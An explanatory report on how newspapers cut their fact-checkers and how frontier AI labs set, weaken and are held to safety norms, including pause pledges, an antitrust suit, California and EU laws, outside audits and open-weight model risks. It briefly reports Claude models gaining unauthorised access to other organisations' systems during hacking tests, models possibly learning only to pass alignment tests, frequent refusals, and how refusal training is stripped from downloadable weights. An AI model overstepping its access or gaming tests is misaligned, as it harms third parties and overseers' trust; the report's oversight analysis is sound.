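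The reply does not apply to false statements in general, even when they are easy to disprove. Congress once made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. It was clear what counted as a lie, the liar was known, and veterans were about as well organised as any group of victims could be. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2012 as a violation of free speech. The next year Congress passed a narrower law that applies only to people who lie about a medal to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

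Norway, which has a different constitution, made a similar distinction. A shop that narrows a model's jaw on a poster must add the label, but a political party can narrow its leader's jaw without one unless it uses the picture to sell something, such as a calendar.

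## Fewer people paid to check

While regulators and platforms took over parts of the editor's job, newspapers were cutting editors. Checking a story costs money and brings in none directly. Publishers had paid for it out of advertising profits, most of which disappeared after 2000.

### What paid for the copy desk

A daily newspaper needed presses, delivery lorries and enough staff to fill its pages, and by the 1980s most American towns supported only one. A shop announcing a sale or a family selling a car had few other ways to reach the whole town, so the paper could charge far more for an advertisement than it cost to print. Singer (2010), in *Journalism Ethics amid Structural Change*, notes that advertising had covered most of newspapers' costs for 150 years. That income also paid for copy editors, staff photographers and lawyers, who brought in no revenue themselves but protected the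 paper from lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

The web made it cheap to publish advertisements as well as news. Classified advertisements brought American newspapers nearly $20 billion in 2000, about 40% of their advertising income. Craigslist, a website with a tiny staff, then let people post most of the same notices for free. Newspapers' total advertising income fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020.

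Publishers hoped to earn the money back online, and by 2010 most newspaper websites had far more visitors than the printed papers had readers. But online advertising is very cheap. Suppose a copy editor costs a paper $50,000 a year and handles 2,000 stories, or $25 per story. If a local story gets 2,000 views and advertisers pay $5 per thousand, it earns $10, which doesn't cover the copy editing, let alone the reporter's pay.

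Papers therefore often checked their web stories less carefully. Jim Franklin of the *Boston Globe* told a 2009 conference that his paper might publish material online unedited and look for problems later. At the *Dallas Morning News*, one editor had three hours at the end of the night for the web. Singer points out that the online version was getting less care than the printed one, though it had the larger audience and both carried the paper's name.

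### Newsroom jobs

Pew Research Center used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to count reporters, editors, photographers and videographers. The figures leave out self-employed people, which excludes most bloggers and freelancers.

| Newsroom employees in the US | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 71,000 | 31,000 |
| Broadcast television | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| Digital-only publishers | 7,400 | 18,000 |
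| Radio | 4,600 | 3,400 |
| All, including cable television | 114,000 | 85,000 |

Digital publishers added about one job for every four that newspapers lost. The combined total stopped falling around 2014 but later fell again. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025), a report from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, found that the number of journalists in all media fell by about 7% between 2023 and 2024, and that digital publishers lost more journalists than newspapers did. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from the newsletter reportearth, put the fall in newspaper jobs that year at 8%. The *Washington Post* then laid off more than 300 journalists.

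Newspapers cut copy editors more deeply than reporters. In a 2008 survey of editors for Pew Research Center's *The Changing Newsroom*, 42% said their papers had cut copy editors in the previous three years, and 12% said they had added some. At larger papers, 67% had made cuts and 2% had added any. Many of the same papers were hiring web editors and videographers. One editor of a big-city paper admitted seeing "more holes" in its stories.

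Daily newspapers employed 10,676 copy editors in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012, according to Poynter's figures from the American Society of News Editors' annual census. That is a 47% drop, compared with 26% for reporters. The category also included layout editors and online producers, so some of the lost jobs had little to do with checking. Some jobs had also moved to regional hubs that edited several papers, and Pew Research Center (2013) noted that papers could choose whether to count their share of a hub's staff. An editor in a distant hub can still fix grammar but is less likely to notice local errors, such as a street placed in the wrong part of town.

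Only 43.8% of papers replied to the census in 2015, down from more than 70% in the previous three years (Poynter, 2015). The society stopped estimating total newsroom jobs the following year (Poynter, 2016), so the best count of American copy desks ended while papers were still cutting them.

### Photographers

In Pew's 2008 survey, 31% of papers had cut photographers and 12% had added some. In 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed its entire photography staff of 28 and trained its reporters to take pictures with iPhones.

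The best figures on photographers worldwide come from surveys of people who entered World Press Photo's contest. *The State of News Photography 2018* (Hadland and Barnett, 2018) reports that the share of respondents working full-time as photographers fell from 74% in 2015 to 59% in 2018. The self-employed share barely moved, from 60% to 62%, so the fall was probably mainly due to photographers needing other work as well, such as teaching. The share who had received in-house training, through which a newsroom could pass on its rules, fell from 25% to 21% over the same period.

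Hadland and Barnett acknowledge that contest entrants do not represent the whole trade. Different people also answered each year, so a change in who entered could account for some of the 15-point drop. But photographers do not appear to have cared less about the rules as their jobs became less secure. The share who called manipulation a very serious problem rose from 76% in 2015 to 85% in 2018, while the share who said they added or removed content fell from 25% to close to 20%. The people still in the trade may have followed the rules as well as before, or even better, while the trade could support fewer photographers.

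### Towns without a newspaper

The latest Medill figures, in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), show that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004, and 238 counties have no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier. People have started about 300 local outlets in the past five years, but most are digital, and Metzger found that over 90% of digital-only local sites were in metropolitan counties.

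Even papers that survive may have very few reporters. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) estimates that the United States had about 40 local journalists per 100,000 people in 2002 and has 7.8 now. Rebuild Local News campaigns for help for local journalism, so it has an interest in showing a large decline, but official data also show a decline.

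Large chains are cutting too. McClatchy, which owns 29 daily papers including the *Miami Herald*, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. Two months later its executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business and that the company would rebuild itself around AI, according to a recording obtained by Keierleber (2026) for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. The executives also described using AI in legal review, one of the checks that newspapers' advertising profits used to pay for.

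### Did accuracy fall?

In 1936 the journalism researcher Mitchell Charnley published a method for measuring newspaper errors that others have used ever since. He clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers, sent them to people the articles cited, and asked them to mark any errors. In 2005 Scott Maier compiled the results of American studies that used this method, and the data journalist Jonathan Stray reprinted his table.

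| Researcher | Year | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

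The table only weakly supports Porlezza and Russ-Mohl's conclusion that error rates have been rising. In 1967 Fred Berry began separating factual errors, such as a wrong date, from "subjective" ones, such as a misleading emphasis, and the share of stories with errors jumped that year. Maier's 61% includes both kinds. Only 48% of the stories he studied had a factual error, which is close to Charnley's 46%. The studies also covered different kinds of newspaper, from Oklahoma weeklies to West Coast dailies.

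The people judging the stories had a stake in them. William Tillinghast put sources' complaints to the reporters, who often insisted they were right, and he concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion. Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Most of the factual errors that sources reported were probably real, though. When researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009, they found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). Only 3.4% of the sources they surveyed rated the errors they found as serious.

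The question is hard to answer mainly because Maier and Meyer gathered their data before papers cut their copy desks. They did so in 2002 and 2003, according to the magazine AJR, when daily papers still had about 10,000 copy editors. Nobody has repeated the study on a similar scale in the United States since. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl used the same method in 2008 and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones (*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, 2012). But only 15% of the Italian sources replied, compared with half of the Swiss, and neither country had earlier figures to measure a change against.

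The older studies do show errors that a full copy desk did not prevent. The most common factual error in the American newspapers Maier studied was misquotation, in 21% of stories, which copy editors were poorly placed to catch because only the reporter and the source know what the source said. Wrong headlines came second, at 15%, and copy editors usually wrote the headlines.

Newspapers rarely corrected their mistakes either. In a part of Maier's study that Slate described, sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, and when 130 sources asked for a correction, papers published four corrections, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*. Many sources never complained, and papers may have judged some errors too small to correct. Even so, the profession was already following its correction rule poorly before it lost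 most of the people who might have enforced it.

### What readers notice and whom they trust

Readers notice editing. Fred Vultee, a former copy editor who teaches at Wayne State University, had 119 people read eight news stories, half of them edited. They rated the edited stories as more professional, better organised and better written. The experiment was small and measured how good the stories seemed. Readers can spot a clumsy sentence on their own, but they need outside information to spot a wrong age or an invented quotation. If a paper cut its copy desk, they could therefore penalise it for worse writing without noticing new factual errors.

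Trust in the news is a poor guide to accuracy for a similar reason. In 2025 Gallup found that 28% of American adults trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount to report fully, accurately and fairly, down from about 70% in the 1970s. The figure was 8% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. Both groups have largely the same newspapers available to them, so a gap that wide must come mainly from politics rather than the number of errors in the papers.

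Many people get news from individuals who have no editor. Pew found in a 2024 national survey that 21% of American adults regularly got news from influencers on social media, including 37% of those under 30. In Medill's poll of the Chicago area, nearly a third got news from creators, but that figure includes people who did so only occasionally. About 77% of the influencers Pew studied had never worked for a news organisation. UNESCO found that few creators check systematically, so this part of the audience has moved to work that the old rules do not bind.

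### Cheap tools, lost advertising and platforms

Accounts of these losses often group several causes together. A summary of the photographers' survey in *The State of News Photography* (World Press Photo Foundation, 2018) mentions smartphones, ignored copyright and struggling media companies in one sentence. Each probably harmed photographers, but the survey cannot show how much.

Cheap tools on their own did little to newsroom employment for two decades. Employment at American daily newspapers peaked at 56,900 journalists in 1990, five years after PageMaker went on sale. About 55,000 remained at the end of 2006, judging by the job losses reported in The Washington Times (2009). Newsrooms therefore shrank by only 3% over 16 years in which typesetters lost their trade and amateurs gained Photoshop and blogs. They then lost 15% of their journalists in two years, as advertising collapsed and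 a recession began. Desktop publishing may even have protected reporters' jobs for a while by making pages cheaper to produce.

Television is also evidence against cheap tools being the main cause. Smartphones made filming nearly free after 2009, yet television stations had as many newsroom employees in 2020 as in 2008. The comparison with newspapers is imperfect, because stations need a government licence, which limits competition, and cable companies pay them fees. But those advantages protected the stations' income, which is what newspapers had lost.

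The strongest evidence about advertising comes from Craigslist, which opened in different cities at different times. The economists Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin compared how newspapers changed after it arrived, separating those that relied heavily on classified advertisements from those that did not. The papers that relied on them cut more newsroom staff and then covered politics less. National events such as the recession hit both kinds of paper at once, so they cannot easily explain the difference. Craigslist published no journalism, so a paper could lose its copy desk even if every reader still preferred professional reporting.

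The effect of platform distribution, in which people find stories through search engines and social media instead of going directly to a newspaper, is harder to isolate. A change to Google's search page reaches every city at once, so there are no unaffected newspapers to compare. Platforms also sell advertising, so they took newspapers' income as well as control over how readers reached them. The timing suggests that distribution matters more now than it did in 2008. Metzger found that page views at 100 of the largest newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, as search engines began answering questions with AI summaries. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' sites.

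McClatchy lost 39% of its visitors in a year but only 17% of its paying digital subscribers. This would be consistent with search engines sending fewer casual readers, although newsroom cuts may also have driven people away. An unnamed person close to the company's executives denied that the layoffs were about AI and blamed business performance. Small papers also faced a steep rise in the price of newsprint in 2026, nearly 18% in a year, partly because American mills had closed or stopped making it.

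## Safety norms at AI labs and what enforces them

Newspapers cut their checkers when they ran short of money. Frontier labs can afford to check their work, but each week they spend checking gives rivals another week to release something better. The best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Since 2019 these companies have developed six main safety norms, which some follow much more closely than others.

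| Lab safety norm | Early instance | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Outside researchers tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before March 2023 | Managers, outside evaluators and, recently, law |
| Train models to refuse harmful requests | ChatGPT, 2022 | Managers and customers |
| Monitor how people use models | OpenAI reviewed customers' applications of GPT-3, 2020 | Control of access |
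| Stage or withhold a release | OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, 2019 | Executives |
| Secure the weights, the parameters that make up a model | OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service, 2020 | Control of access and commercial interest |
| Publish safety reports | OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, 2023 | Reputation and, recently, law |

### The norms in practice

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still concluded, partly from the trend in earlier models and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had no power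 to block the release, so its evaluation was not a pre-publication check of the kind newspapers use.

Labs train models to refuse by rewarding them for declining harmful requests. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that block conversations about building biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to critics that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts of this kind (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He listed the classifiers among safety measures that had cost Anthropic business.

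Filters and monitoring cover every customer because the lab controls the computers that run the model. The lab can read requests, block them and close accounts, much as a newspaper that owned the only press in town could refuse to print something. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that control. Other labs guard their weights partly because a rival with a copy could sell the same service.

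Executives decide whether to delay a release. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for almost nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Amodei counts the delay of Anthropic's Mythos models among the company's costly decisions. Anthropic also has an internal system, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

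A lab can dismiss an engineer who skips a safety test, but often nobody can overrule the executives. The newspapers Breed studied had the same weakness, because editors disciplined reporters and the publisher answered to no one. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's report card on nine AI companies, an expert panel urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. Customers are little help because, although they notice when a model refuses a harmless question, they cannot see whether the lab skipped a safety test.

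### Promises to pause

Labs began to write down their norms in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing policies of this type. Anthropic defined levels of model ability and the protections each would require, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

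OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

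If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 of every 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen and a rival released a model that blocked 60, OpenAI could drop to 80 and still be more protective. It would have to judge that the drop added little overall risk, but it could argue that anyone it refused would use the rival's model instead. If every lab had a clause allowing this, the least careful lab would influence the standard for all of them.

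Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

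The argument has some merit, since a lab that stops alone loses customers and researchers without making its rivals more careful. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, which is when the revised policy no longer requires a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), governments had not yet created a durable alternative.

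Anthropic tightened other parts of its policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July requires regular risk reports and sets out how outside reviewers examine them. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models that it uses only internally. These changes require a lab to explain itself but not to stop. Labs still sometimes slow down by choice. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after their models misbehaved.

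### The antitrust suit

Pledges that depend on what rivals do would be easier to keep if rivals made them together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down for safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies' agreement was illegal because it would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

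The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The staff meant this as a reason for governments to step in.

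The case depends largely on whether four executives who endorse an idea in public have made an agreement. If they have, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers ethics rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not let a profession decide that competition itself is dangerous. A shared standard for testing models is probably legally safer than a shared speed limit, because it restricts less of what the companies sell.

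Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

### Laws that hold labs to their own frameworks

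Europe and California already had laws that draw on the labs' frameworks. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code's safety chapter, which commits them to writing a framework, assessing risks before release and reporting serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to everyone who sells such models in Europe. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

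California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A lab chooses the rules in its framework and is then bound by them, like a newsroom that adopts the Society of Professional Journalists' code. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

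A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework", separate from its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI has also written a document for the California and European laws, which covers internal use only in some cases. SB 53 also lets labs revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

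Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. The company has since shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

The newest measure is the accord that Trump and AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. Each company promised to have a model-safety team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls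 by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due. The companies will also choose their own auditors, whereas World Press Photo itself hires the analysts who check photographers' contest entries. Cotra sees a deeper difficulty in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs publish results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An analyst can prove that a photographer removed a shadow by comparing the photo with the camera file, but a safety auditor has nothing equivalent to compare a model with.

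*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force. The FTC has sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises, so it might in principle do the same over broken safety promises. It also enforces antitrust law, and its chairman's role on the task force probably makes a government antitrust case against the signatories less likely. Private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue.

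### How well labs keep their rules

Outsiders mostly have to judge labs by what the labs disclose. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, and the average score was 53%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security and kept the details private, so the scores reflect disclosure as well as conduct.

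The Future of Life Institute's index has the same limitation. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
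| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Only five of these nine best-known developers have published a full framework, and having one doesn't guarantee a good grade. The panel found no procedure at xAI that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release, and ranked it below two Chinese companies whose ratings largely reflected their country's regulations. No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers its plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

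The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades, since a harsh reviewer is likely to grade every company harshly.

METR has looked more closely at one lab, Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published in October 2025 alongside a review by METR. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found that the February report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

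In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts.

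METR's evaluators had much more access in a further review in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. One conclusion was that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had recently revised it.

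Anthropic disclosed the clearest lapses itself. The bioweapon classifiers it introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, and The Next Web puts the number of unfiltered chats at 133 million. Contractors are much less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, but the gap lasted 11 months at a company that regards the filters as one of its main protections.

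In another case, preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator led a lab to find an incident it had missed. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during three hacking tests, which an evaluation partner had misconfigured and left connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and believed it had found all such incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set they had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

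Outsiders also exposed Janet Cooke's story and the cloned smoke over Beirut, but they could work from what the newspaper or agency had published. METR needed transcripts that Anthropic could have refused to share. Labs that publish less than Anthropic may have had as many lapses or more, but a comparison of disclosed failures would make them look safer.

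## What happened as capable models became downloadable

METR could review Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic had kept them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no transcripts from the people who run the model on their own machines.

### What people download

A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers. To write the next word, a program combines them with numbers that represent the text so far, mostly by multiplying and adding. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the words the program produces.

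The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's page for it (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Running such a model is harder than storing it. Z.ai, another Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, far beyond a typical home computer. But people can rent a large enough machine by the hour, and smaller models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

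Most safeguards do not come with a downloaded model, because filters and monitoring run on the developer's own computers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model but can't make anyone run it. Training a model to refuse requests changes its weights, so that safeguard is part of the download. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and removing the refusals takes far less work than building the model did.

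*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Most users don't have to reverse it themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards removed.

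If a lab finds a fault in a closed model, whose weights it keeps private, it can patch or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, people copy them, share them and run them out of the developer's sight, so the developer permanently loses those options. This permanence also attracts users. AISI points out that a hospital or company can rely on an open model not to change or disappear, and can adapt it and run it without sending data to anyone. Some of AISI's safety research also needs access to weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer, and notes that few researchers have worked on safety tools for these models.

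### How far open models lag

The strongest models are closed, and several organisations have estimated how long open models take to catch up. They find the closed model that an open model roughly equals and count the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other, so the lag in months depends a good deal on how one converts points into time.

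The index's score for any single model is also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days later.

AISI tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page, and with a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The short tasks ranged from beginner to expert level. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

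The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2. Like AISI, it rated the model on par with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but it rated the model's general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

| Open models | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
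| Leading models, October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Leading models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
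| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The variation comes partly from task length, since open models fall further behind on tasks with many steps. The security company Irregular found the same weakness in GLM-5.2. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often got through the early stages of the long attacks in one of Irregular's test suites but finished none of them. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan.

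Public test questions can also make a lag look shorter, because they may end up in a model's training data and the model then scores well partly from memory. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

The measured lag also depends on the test date, because it is the time since closed models reached the level that the open model has now matched. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI does not claim to know whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. Open models have sometimes stalled. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of a single benchmark, found that they had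 not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how large the remaining gap was. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The simulated network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so this result applies to small, badly protected networks.

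Open models were improving fast, though. On the same Chrome test, which awards partial credit, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 32%. A month later, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability between open and closed models had become small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Opus 5 $2.34.

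AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their joint test to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal may get more help from an open model than from a closed one that is several months ahead.

### What developers test and what models refuse

Testers of a closed model can focus on what customers might get out of it through the lab's own service, but testers of an open model also need to know what it can do after somebody has modified it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, argues that current testing practices mostly ignore such differences. It proposes four standards for open models and reviews 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four,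 and most met none.

The developers hadn't broken any promises, since the standards were Paskov and colleagues' own proposals. Like the AI Safety Index, the review depended on what developers disclosed. Still, suitable tests were feasible. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a private copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that even this copy fell short of the level its framework treats as high risk.

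SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tested how models respond to dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks useful for both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report.

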